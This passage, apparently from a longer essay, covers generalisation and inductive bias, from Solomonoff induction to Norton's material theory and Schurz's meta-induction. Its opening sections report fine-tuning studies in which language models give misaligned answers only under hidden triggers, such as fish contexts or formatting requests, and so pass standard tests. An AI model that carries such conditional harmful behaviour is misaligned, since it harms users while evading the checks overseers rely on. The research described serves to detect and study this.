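Most of these tests used ordinary questions without special instructions. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass them and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python strings. Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code works better than mixing the two, but it doesn't remove the problem completely. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned answers to the formatted questions 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate on the standard ones.

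Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset in which all the fish recipes, and no others, contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It had learned to give harmful answers beyond recipes, but only when the context related to fish. This rule also fits every training example.

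The control dataset in which users asked for insecure code had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues presented the standard questions as material for a class. The rate for models trained on secure code was close to zero. GPT-4o models trained on the control dataset had a rate of only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

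Inoculated models have similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, the models almost never called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back, although the results varied greatly between random seeds. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating the inoculation prompt also often produced misaligned behaviour when models were inoculated at an earlier stage of training.

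Training a model on its own answers reduces misalignment in some cases. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had generated under an inoculation prompt, it was misaligned 11.6% of the time once the prompt was restored, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. Dubiński and colleagues tested this because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own outputs. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that setting, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that standard tests might miss some of what remains.

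*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a way to remove the trigger's effect. After inoculation, the method restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it does without the prompt. This adds examples on which the conditional rule has a high loss. An engineer who wrote the inoculation prompt knows which trigger to include, but one whose data accidentally contain poisonous fish recipes would first have to find out that fish are the trigger.

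## Simplicity as a universal bias

The model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only when the context involved fish, so it had learned a conditional harmful rule. Ebtekar and colleagues coin the word "saferous" to describe the general problem. Let E be anything that is true throughout training and false afterwards. An answer is saferous if it is safe while E is true and dangerous otherwise. Every safe answer in the training data is therefore also saferous, so the data fit both the rule "give safe answers" and the rule "give saferous answers".

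The saferous rule takes longer to state, because it needs the word "safe", a condition and an exception. Many other unwanted rules have this form, such as "cat or dog, but swap the answer if the top-left pixel is yellow". So perhaps a single bias toward rules with short descriptions could work in every domain. Solomonoff turned this idea into a mathematical theory of prediction.

### Solomonoff's mixture

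The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. K(x) is low for a million repetitions of 01, because a short loop prints them, and almost certainly high for a record of two million coin flips.

Solomonoff induction treats every program as a predictor that gives a probability to each possible next bit. Multiplying program i's probabilities for the successive bits of x gives νᵢ(x), its probability for the whole sequence. If program i is ℓᵢ bits long, Solomonoff's mixture is

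M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x).

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The predicted probability of the next bit is M of the extended sequence divided by M of the sequence so far. This gives more influence to programs that have predicted well.

The total log loss of a predictor ν on x is −log₂ ν(x). If ν's program is ℓ bits long, then

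M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) ν(x), and so
−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + ℓ.

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The second line bounds the mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with ν, by the same amount for every sequence, however long. For a mixture with other weights, −log₂ of the predictor's weight replaces ℓ.

In the 19-label example, suppose the identity, f₁, gets half the weight and the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less share the other half equally. Each polynomial then has a weight of 1/260,642, and −log₂ of this is 18.0 bits. If the true function is the cubic f₂, which agrees with the identity at 4, 8 and 11 but gives 9 at 0, the mixture's total loss on the labels at 4, 8 and 11 is 1.0 bit. At input 0 it gives the correct label a probability of only about 1 in 130,000, which adds 17.0 bits. Only f₂ then fits the labels seen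 so far, so the other 15 labels add no loss. The total is 18.0 bits, exactly the limit, compared with 81 bits for giving all labels equal probabilities throughout. If the true function is the identity, the mixture's total loss is only 1.0 bit.

The regret bound also limits the number of errors. A program that generates a sequence predicts it without loss, so the mixture's total loss on that sequence is at most the program's length. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its loss is at least one bit. The mixture therefore makes at most K(x) errors on a computable sequence x, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

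### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no predictor that a computer can run learns every sequence that a computer can generate. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short proof. For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because p is. After t bits, p's total log loss is at least t bits, while a program that carries out the construction predicts the whole sequence with no loss.

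For example, the coin predictor with an even prior over all biases gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). Suppose each flip lands on the side the predictor considers less likely, with ties going to heads. The predictor starts at 1/2, so the first flip is heads. It then gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the second flip is tails, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The sequence therefore keeps alternating between heads and tails. After 100 flips, the predictor has lost 103 bits on this obvious pattern. An engineer could add a program for alternating sequences, but the enlarged predictor would still be computable, and the same construction would produce another sequence on which it fails.

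Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that produces x. These estimates only rise, but a prediction is a ratio of two of them and can move in either direction, so nobody can tell how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the computation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

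The regret bound also depends on the log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues show that when a predictor must name the next bit outright and the loss is the number of mistakes, Putnam's construction works against Solomonoff's mixture too. It produces a sequence on which the mixture gets every bit wrong, while at least one of the predictors "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They consider this sequence unnatural, since generating it requires the incomputable mixture.

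### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. If U and V are both universal, meaning that each can imitate any other computer, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes U imitate V. To see this, put that program in front of V's shortest program for x. This result, the invariance theorem, shows that changing the computer changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant. A constant of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a sequence of a billion bits, but in the 19-label example the three observed labels carry only 13 bits.

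There is no upper limit on c. Sterkenburg notes that for any given sequence, we can choose two computers on which its complexities differ by any amount. Leike and Hutter mention a universal computer that has no programs of m bits or fewer. On that computer, the regret bound cannot guarantee fewer than m errors on any sequence. The same problem arises in ordinary language. If a language has a word for "saferous" but none for "safe", the safe rule is the longer one, because it has to be stated as "be saferous while E is true, and the opposite of saferous otherwise".

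Data eventually correct a predictor that starts with a bad universal prior, because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent that starts with such a prior may never get the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

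Leike and Hutter's first construction is for an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions. They choose a universal computer on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a given step is 1, the computer swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. All settings of these bits have equal weight, so the resulting actions are completely random whatever the agent does, and every way of behaving has the same expected reward. They acknowledge that this computer is unnatural, and that its effect disappears if the agent lives longer while the computer stays the same.

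The second construction can make AIXI follow almost any fixed plan. It puts about half the prior weight on a world that looks ordinary while the agent follows the plan, but never gives reward again once it deviates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one version of this prior makes the agent expect less than 0.01 from any deviation, so it follows the plan as long as the plan offers more than 0.01. While it does so, its observations are equally probable in the ordinary world and the punishing one, so they never weaken its expectation of punishment. Leike and Hutter suggest that adding deliberate exploration would reduce the problem.

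These results do not affect the regret bound for prediction, but they show that a universal prior is not necessarily a good one. Anyone who recommends a preference for short programs therefore has to say which computer should run them, and why.

### Accessibility from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the length of the shortest pointer to a piece of information. For example, a person can share *Hamlet* by sending the full text, or a compressed file if the recipient has the right software. A one-line download command is enough for a recipient with an internet connection, and the title is enough for one who knows the play by heart.

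An information vantage point is all the information someone already has. Formally, it is a universal computer U with an oracle q, a store of existing data that programs can read. The store might hold a snapshot of the web, including programming languages, datasets and trained models. A short program can then use a long one in the store by pointing to it. If an engineer has access to a better-suited computer, q already contains an interpreter for it, so the large constant c shrinks to the length of a pointer.

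Let M^q be Solomonoff's mixture on this computer, and M^(p,q) the same mixture when programs can also read the code p of a rival predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues measure the information that p holds about the data x, beyond what q already provides, by

I(p : x | q) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)].

This is the number of bits that access to p would save in predicting x. Their Theorem 3 states that

loss of M^q on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant,

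where the constant depends only on U. The proof is short. With access to p's code, the mixture can imitate p, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of p's probability for x. The regret is log₂ of p's probability divided by M^q(x). Replacing the numerator with M^(p,q)(x) turns this into I(p : x | q), which may be much larger than the regret but can be smaller by at most a constant.

A rival can therefore do much better than M^q only if its code already contains information about the data. In a second theorem, Ebtekar and colleagues show that a short program cannot be expected to supply much of this information, even if it uses random numbers. If a program of r bits writes the rival's code, the code's expected information about x is at most r bits plus a constant.

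In the 19-label example, the labels at 4, 8 and 11 arrive first. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can easily write a program that settles on the identity after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. A program could settle on f₂ that early only if someone had put information equivalent to the three examples into its code. The formula for f₂ contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11, and there is no reason to choose those numbers before the data arrive. If the true function is f₂, a rival with f₂ in its code will beat M^q, but only because of the extra bits in that code.

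Most of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three examples are even less accessible, because listing their labels is about the shortest way to describe them. A rival with such a list in its code predicts all 19 labels without loss, while M^q loses about 81 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, because the list itself contains about 81 bits.

The difference between lines and rigged cubics is therefore in what people could have written down in advance. The constant in the theorem could easily exceed 13 bits, so in an example this small the theorem is only an illustration and gives no usable guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that one can choose U to keep the constants small. The theorem also compares M^q only with its rivals. If the truth is f₂, M^q will probably still predict the wrong label at input 0. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that we cannot be sure the world has any structure,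 and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

Putting old data in the oracle is also different from learning from them. Suppose the old data are a million zeros. A learner that treats them as the start of the sequence gives almost all its probability to 0 as the next bit. A learner that can only look them up in the oracle must still give 1 a substantial probability, because the theorem compares it with other predictors on the new data alone, and "always 1" is a short program. The first approach gives a lower total loss over many tasks, while the second gives a separate guarantee for each task.

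The classifier's mistake about the cow on the beach could come from a flaw in the learner or a gap in its information. Which one it is depends on whether M^q, given the same photographs and background information, would also rely on the grass. If it wouldn't, a better general algorithm could avoid the mistake. If it would, no such algorithm can help, and engineers have to find out what people know about cows that the learner doesn't. Nobody can run M^q to check which case holds.

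### Sterkenburg's objection

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory gives little guidance to people who build learning systems. Every system they build is computable, so by Putnam's argument it lacks the mixture's one attractive property, the ability to eventually learn every computable pattern. Every actual learner therefore makes restrictive assumptions that suit only some data.

He also doubts that the mixture succeeds because it gives short programs more weight. The proof that it converges requires only that every candidate has positive weight. A mixture that gave its largest weights to a billion long programs picked at random would converge on the same sequences, as long as every other program kept some weight. The extra weight on short programs in an ordinary mixture affects how soon it learns each pattern, and that depends on the choice of computer.

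Some researchers describe modern networks as approximations to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg replies that this description fits every computable method. For any such method, one can design a universal computer that, within a certain time limit, runs only that method. The method then counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture.

Ebtekar and colleagues published six months after Sterkenburg's chapter, and their vantage point answers part of his objection. It ties the choice of computer to the information a particular person or system has, so an engineer can't pick a strange computer just to justify a favourite method. But M^q is still incomputable, and their theory leaves out limits on computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues want to use M^q as a benchmark for real systems, whereas Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to find out which biases a real system has and which data those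 biases suit.

Data and a training objective are not enough from the oracle's vantage point either, because the oracle also has everything the engineer had before training. This is much the same as what Norton calls content from outside.

### Measured simplicity in neural networks

If networks favoured simple functions before training, this would help explain why one kind of learner works in so many domains. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested for this bias using functions that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. They measured a function's complexity by how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten its string.

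In one experiment, the weights of a ten-layer network of tanh units were drawn at random 100 million times, and the function each network computed was recorded. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakened this bias toward simple functions, but the same change has hardly any effect in networks of ReLU units.

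Next, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks that started from the wide distribution made far more errors than those that started from the narrow one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance. Both kinds of network had the same data, architecture and objective, so this is further evidence that the answer to reading 2 is "no".

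Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the networks with the weaker preference for simplicity, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to stop complex functions from dominating, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with the stronger preference, each function's probability fell with complexity fast enough to roughly cancel this growth.

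Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a related result for "guess and check", which draws random networks until one fits the training data. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels. Let P be the probability that a random wide network computes the same function as the teacher. Then a network found by guess and check has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples exceeds

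[ln(1/P) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

This is because guess and check needs at most about 1/P draws on average. In effect, it chooses from a class of about 1/P functions, and a small class limits overfitting.

P can be surprisingly large because a wide network has many ways to copy a narrow one. Take a network with 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, in which each parameter has 256 possible values including zero. It has 22,001 parameters. To copy a teacher with five hidden units, it needs the right values for the 105 parameters that feed five of its own units. Its 1,000 output weights must either match the teacher's or be zero, and the output's one other parameter must also match. This constrains 1,106 parameters and leaves the other 20,895 free to take any value. For an error below 10% with 95% probability, the formula requires about 61,000 examples. A bound that counted all the parameters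 would require about 1.2 million.

Buzaglo and colleagues did not measure whether real data have narrow teachers, and their guarantee covers only test examples from the training distribution. A narrow network is also different from a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues note that small networks can represent small circuits, but leave open whether networks favour short programs in general.

Sterkenburg accepts that the findings of Mingard and colleagues may be important, but objects to treating Lempel–Ziv complexity as a proxy for universal simplicity. This measure belongs to one family of compression methods, and a network whose preferences match it has one particular bias. He thinks the next step is to find out when that bias is appropriate.

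### Tasks where simplicity hurts

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* provides some of this evidence. It measures a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs, and compares the ReLU with an activation function learned for each dataset.

On four standard small-image datasets, the learned activation functions hardly improved classification. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. When the network instead had to predict the number of the correct class, with squared error as the loss, ReLU networks did worse and learned activation functions clearly helped. The more accurate networks also tended to be more complex.

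This may be because of how the classes are numbered. In CIFAR-10, one of the four datasets, cars are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so the output has to change sharply between pictures that look alike. Both tasks used the same images and correct classes, but changing the output and loss made the usual preference for simple functions less suitable. So a designer who changes the objective may also need an architecture with a different bias.

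On 16 tables of real-world data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. In such tables, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can correspond to a large change in the correct answer. The best level of complexity varied between tables.

These results count against a preference for functions that change gradually, which is different from a preference for short programs. For example, a very short program can test whether a whole number is odd, but its output changes from each number to the next. A learner that favours short programs could find this function easily, but it is highly complex by the measure used for these networks, and a small ReLU network cannot compute it over a long range of numbers.

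## What could justify a bias

A preference for functions that change gradually works well on photographs and badly on many tables of data. An engineer with a new table, or with photographs from a new place, needs a reason to expect an old preference to work there. Reading 3 calls for such a reason, but David Hume's eighteenth-century argument suggests that none exists. A deductive argument can't supply one, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. An inductive argument (the preference has worked before, so it will work again) relies on the kind of inference it is meant to justify. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repeats Wesley Salmon's demonstration that this circular argument is worth little, because the same kind of argument supports counter-induction, which predicts the opposite of whatever induction predicts. Counter-induction has failed so far,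 so by its own rule it will succeed from now on.

### Facts that warrant an inference

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Both have the form "some A are B, so all A are B", but only the inference about bismuth is good. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though there are exceptions such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. Wax is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. Norton concludes that facts about a domain warrant the inferences people make in it.

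A warranting fact also determines which properties one may generalise. Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, describes how Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, saw that its crystals looked like those of barium chloride, and concluded that this was true of radium chloride in general. Her sample was also in Paris and at about room temperature, but she didn't conclude that all radium chloride is. Nineteenth-century crystal research had shown that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. This principle applies to the shape of the crystals but not to their location.

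Norton argues that an inductive conclusion rules out some possibilities that the evidence allows, so any such inference would fail in some conceivable circumstances. Whether we are in those circumstances is a question of fact. He then argues that no single fact can warrant all inductive inferences. John Stuart Mill proposed the uniformity of nature as such a fact, but nature is uniform only in certain respects, and anyone who lists them has to rely on particular facts again.

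In one of his examples, a falling body covers distances of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in successive units of time. Infinitely many rules continue this sequence, but one further fact leaves only one of them. Galileo's experiments suggested that the ratios between the distances stay the same whatever unit of time one chooses. If we double the unit, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The only laws of fall with this property make the total distance proportional to tᵖ, where t is the time elapsed and p is a fixed power. The total is 1 after one unit and 4 after two, so 2ᵖ = 4 and p = 2.

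Two measurements therefore determine the law for all later times, provided the law does not depend on the unit of time. The ReLU network that learned x², by contrast, continued in a straight line beyond its training data however many examples it had. The inference from two measurements fails for a body falling through air. Such a body approaches a constant speed after a time that depends on the body and the air, so the choice of unit matters.

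### Whether the facts need support too

People learn facts about elements and crystals by induction, so Hume's problem seems to return. A fact can't support itself without circularity, and if it rests on other facts, those need support too. In 2003 Norton accepted this regress but considered it harmless, because scientists already trace it back when asked for their reasons. He thought a theory with universal rules of induction was worse off, since it has to justify each rule by a further induction about rules, which nobody ever carries out. He left open where the chains of facts end, but suggested that they may end in plain facts of experience.

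Schurz and Paul Thorn objected that the facts in such a chain have to become more and more general, until they reach something like Mill's uniformity of nature. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, replies that support in a mature science has no such hierarchy. Its propositions support one another in a large tangle, and some chains of support may lead back to where they started, which he thinks is harmless. He compares someone who finds each proposition well supported but still doubts the whole to an engineer who has checked every beam of a building and still doubts that it can stand.

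False claims can support one another just as true ones can. A sceptic could replace every fact with a "saferous" version that agrees with it until tomorrow and differs afterwards, and the new facts would fit together equally well. Norton answers that changing every fact in this way, including the background facts, is indistinguishable from changing nothing. Engineers usually face a milder problem, in which only a few facts have changed. The material theory is useful here because it implies that they should check whether the particular fact behind an inference still holds.

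Norton also distinguishes which inferences are good from how anyone can know that they are. A fact can warrant an inference even if nobody knows the fact. So a classifier that recognises cows by their shape may have a good warrant that its designers have never considered. The designers are entitled to trust it only if they know both that cows keep their shape and that the classifier uses shape. Curie knew which property she was generalising, but people who train a network often don't know which property it uses.

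### Pruning a network to fit local facts

Petr Spelda and Vit Stritecky apply Norton's theory to neural networks in *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* They start from uniform convergence, the guarantee that justifies ERM where it holds. The known guarantees fail for large networks, which can memorise their training data. Bounds that depend only on the hypothesis class are too loose to exclude anything, and those that depend on the size of the trained weights can get worse with more data. In experiments by Nagarajan and Kolter, such weight-dependent bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, where m is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data made them almost five times as large, even though the actual test error fell.

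Spelda and Stritecky compare this with Norton's no-go theorem, in which strengths of support are stable under refinement only if they are all equal. A bound that shifts as the data grow could likewise become stable only if one limit were imposed for all sample sizes, which would make it uninformative. They acknowledge that the instability has different causes, adding evidence in their case and splitting possibilities in Norton's, but they propose the same remedy of bringing in content from outside.

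They find this content in the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin put forward in 2019. It holds that a large network contains a much smaller one, a "winning ticket", that can reach about the same test accuracy when trained alone. The search for a ticket works as follows:

1. Save the network's random starting weights, then train it.
2. Delete a fraction of the connections, choosing those whose trained weights are closest to zero.
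3. Return the remaining weights to their saved values and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is small enough.

If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining connections, ten rounds leave about 11% of the original connections. The small network has to keep its original starting weights, because new random ones don't work as well. Small size is therefore not enough, which is one reason Spelda and Stritecky reject simplicity as the justification. For larger networks and harder datasets, Frankle and colleagues had to reset the weights to the values they had after a short period of training, instead of to their starting values. They chose a point in training from which two copies of the network, trained on the examples in different orders, would end at solutions joined by a straight path along which the error does not rise.

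Norton recommends moving the risk in an inference from a general rule, whose reliability is hard to judge, to a specific fact that people can investigate. Spelda and Stritecky argue that pruning does this. Before training, an engineer trusts a general architecture because it has worked elsewhere. Pruning then adapts it to the training data, so the remaining risk lies in facts about those data. Morcos and colleagues found that tickets found on one collection of natural images could do well on others, which suggests that the pruned structure had captured something about natural images in general.

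The comparison with Norton's theorem is loose, however. A growing upper bound shows that a particular proof has failed, but training error may still be a good guide, and Spelda and Stritecky claim only that it might not be. It is also unclear how much pruning adds to the justification. They judge a pruned network by its accuracy on test examples, and the same test would support the original network just as well. With 10,000 fresh examples, the measured error rate of any one fixed network, pruned or not, is within 1.4 percentage points of its expected error with 95% probability. So pruning may help to explain why a network generalises, but the test provides most of the reason to trust the network.

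Spelda and Stritecky limit their justification to independent examples from a fixed distribution, including those the network meets after deployment. They describe the expectation that the data will stay the same as itself a strong inductive inference. Their justification therefore does not cover OOD generalisation. If a large network has learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, pruning can find a small network that does the same and matches the large one's accuracy on pastures. Nothing in the procedure favours a small network that uses shape. When the cows are on a beach, the local facts have changed and the justification no longer holds. Spelda and Stritecky recommend turning to Schurz's theory at that point.

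### Weighting predictors by their record

Schurz accepts that nobody can prove in advance that a method of prediction will be reliable. He tries to prove that one method is optimal, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best method available, even if they all do badly. Hans Reichenbach had tried to show this for ordinary induction, but failed because nothing rules out a better method, such as real clairvoyance. Schurz's method, which he calls meta-induction, applies induction to the methods themselves. If a clairvoyant keeps being right, the meta-inductivist follows the clairvoyant's predictions.

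Suppose that m methods each predict the next event as a number between 0 and 1. After each round, a method receives a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 minus the distance between its prediction and the outcome. If Sᵢ is the total score of method i after n rounds, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(ηSᵢ), with η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)),

and the meta-inductive prediction is the weighted average of the m predictions. For any sequence of events and any such collection of methods,

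best average score − meta-inductive average score ≤ 1.77 √(ln m / n).

With ten methods, the right-hand side is 0.27 after 100 rounds, 0.08 after 1,000 and 0.03 after 10,000. With a million methods, these figures would be only about two and a half times as large. The proof requires a convex loss but no assumption about how the events arise, so the guarantee holds even if the distribution shifts or an opponent tries to deceive the learner. A learner that simply imitates the method with the best record doesn't have this guarantee, because an opponent could make each method fail as soon as the learner starts to imitate it.

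Schurz then uses the methods' track records to justify ordinary induction. To the extent that inductive methods have predicted better than the alternatives, the meta-inductivist has reason to keep favouring them. This step avoids circularity because it rests on the theorem rather than on induction alone.

The guarantee is relative to the methods in the pool, much as ERM's guarantee is relative to a hypothesis class and the vantage-point theorem to the information someone already has. Schurz says that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent methods to draw on. If every classifier in the pool identifies cows by the grass, their weighted average does too. The learner must also find out the correct answer after each prediction, or at least how well its own choice turned out.

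The bound also averages over the whole record, which matters after a sudden change. Suppose the pool consists of the ground rule and the shape rule. In the first 1,000 photographs the ground rule is always right, while the shape rule is right 900 times because some animals are partly hidden. Then all the cows move to sand and all the camels to grass, and from then on the shape rule is always right and the ground rule always wrong. The shape rule has about 0.06% of the weight when the change happens, 2.6% after 50 more photographs, half after 100 and 97% after 150. The guarantee holds throughout, although the combined predictor is almost completely wrong for most of the first 100 photographs after the change. Clearing the record at that point would have let it adapt much faster, but someone would first have had to notice the change.

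### Wolpert's objection

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. His no-free-lunch theorems still imply that every rule for combining predictors is right half the time, averaged over all sequences of binary events or over all priors. The regret bound compares methods on the same sequence, and Wolpert argues that in standard Bayesian decision theory such comparisons give no reason to prefer a method. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so the guarantee does little to justify what they do.

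A pool of two candidates, "always 0" and "always 1", shows how both results can hold. Over all possible sequences of 100 binary events, the meta-inductive predictor has an average score of exactly 50. The better candidate for each sequence has an average score of about 54, but we can identify it only afterwards. The meta-inductive predictor scores about 99 on 100 ones in a row, but it does worse on other sequences. When zeros and ones strictly alternate, it scores about 45 because it keeps favouring the candidate that was right last time, while both candidates score 50.

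Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, raises the same objection as Wolpert's earlier critics, that both of these averages amount to a uniform prior. In the long run, this prior gives zero probability to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods, even though there are uncountably many. Schurz admits that the short run is harder, because the average scores are equal there for some loss functions. His defence is that meta-induction does very well when events are regular and avoids heavy losses when they are not. The scores of 99 and 45 are an example of this trade-off.

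Wolpert also constructs a prior under which anti-cross-validation does better than chance and cross-validation does worse. Schurz answers that the theorem covers only methods whose predictions the learner can obtain. If anti-cross-validation is one of them and keeps predicting best, the learner's weights will move to it.

The remaining dispute is whether being close to the best available method counts as a justification. Wolpert shows that being close to the best method creates no expectation of beating chance, and Schurz never claimed that it did. For someone who has to make predictions anyway, a bound that holds for every sequence is a good reason to combine predictors this way, but not a reason to believe the next prediction.

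### Assumptions that engineers already make

Some scientists and philosophers would reject the demand for facts about the domain, because they think machine learning lets data determine the conclusions without any theory. Versions of this view appear in work by Boge, Boon, and Srećković and colleagues. Andrews (2025) argues against it in *The Immortal Science of ML*, using "theory" broadly to include any knowledge or conception of the subject. Inductive inference needs background assumptions, so either machine learning isn't inductive or theory enters somewhere. Andrews finds that it enters when people formulate the problem, collect and select the data, design the model, train it, and evaluate it.

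In the wildlife example, someone decided to predict species, where to put the cameras, and which pictures to hold back for testing. Each decision involves assumptions about animals or places. Andrews warns that researchers who suppress such assumptions may mistake a statistical artefact for real structure, or an arbitrary modelling choice for a discovery. Written assumptions are also easier to check when conditions change, which fits Norton's advice about risk.

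Andrews denies that inductions lie on a scale from theory-driven to data-driven, and holds that nobody can quantify the contributions of theory and data. Boopathy and colleagues' figures for missing bits changed enormously with the space of functions they started from. Their count therefore depends on an earlier theoretical choice, as Andrews would expect, although it might seem to quantify the two contributions.

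### A classifier at a new site

Beery and colleagues' classifier had about twice the error rate at new places as at familiar cameras. Suppose a park wants to use it in another valley. A test at the familiar cameras supports the lower error rate only for those cameras. One could extend Spelda and Stritecky's reasoning by treating the valley as a random draw from a fixed distribution of places, but then each place counts as one example. Ten randomly chosen test sites, even with thousands of photographs from each, would let us estimate the average error across places only to within 43 percentage points, by the same calculation that gave 1.4 points for 10,000 photographs.

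On Norton's account, the park could have grounds for trusting the classifier before the classifier has seen any pictures from the valley. Coyotes there have the same anatomy as coyotes elsewhere, which supports relying on shape. No comparable fact supports relying on the local vegetation or the make of the camera. The park would still have to check which of these the classifier uses, for instance by testing it on the same animals against different backgrounds. How strongly the park's trust is justified depends on the facts, and Norton's theory gives no error rate.

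Schurz's method doesn't require such knowledge. The park could run ten classifiers side by side, pay someone to label the pictures as they arrive, and start a new record for the valley. After 1,000 labelled pictures, the combined predictor's average score would be within 0.08 of the best classifier's, whatever the valley is like. But if the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, the combined predictor isn't guaranteed to do better, and almost nothing is guaranteed about its performance on the first night.

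That delay is acceptable for counting coyotes. It would not be acceptable for the language model that had learned to give harmful answers when the context involved fish, because the evidence against the model would be harm to its users. Someone who wants to rely on such a model before any harm occurs needs to know how it generalises, which ordinary test questions did not reveal.
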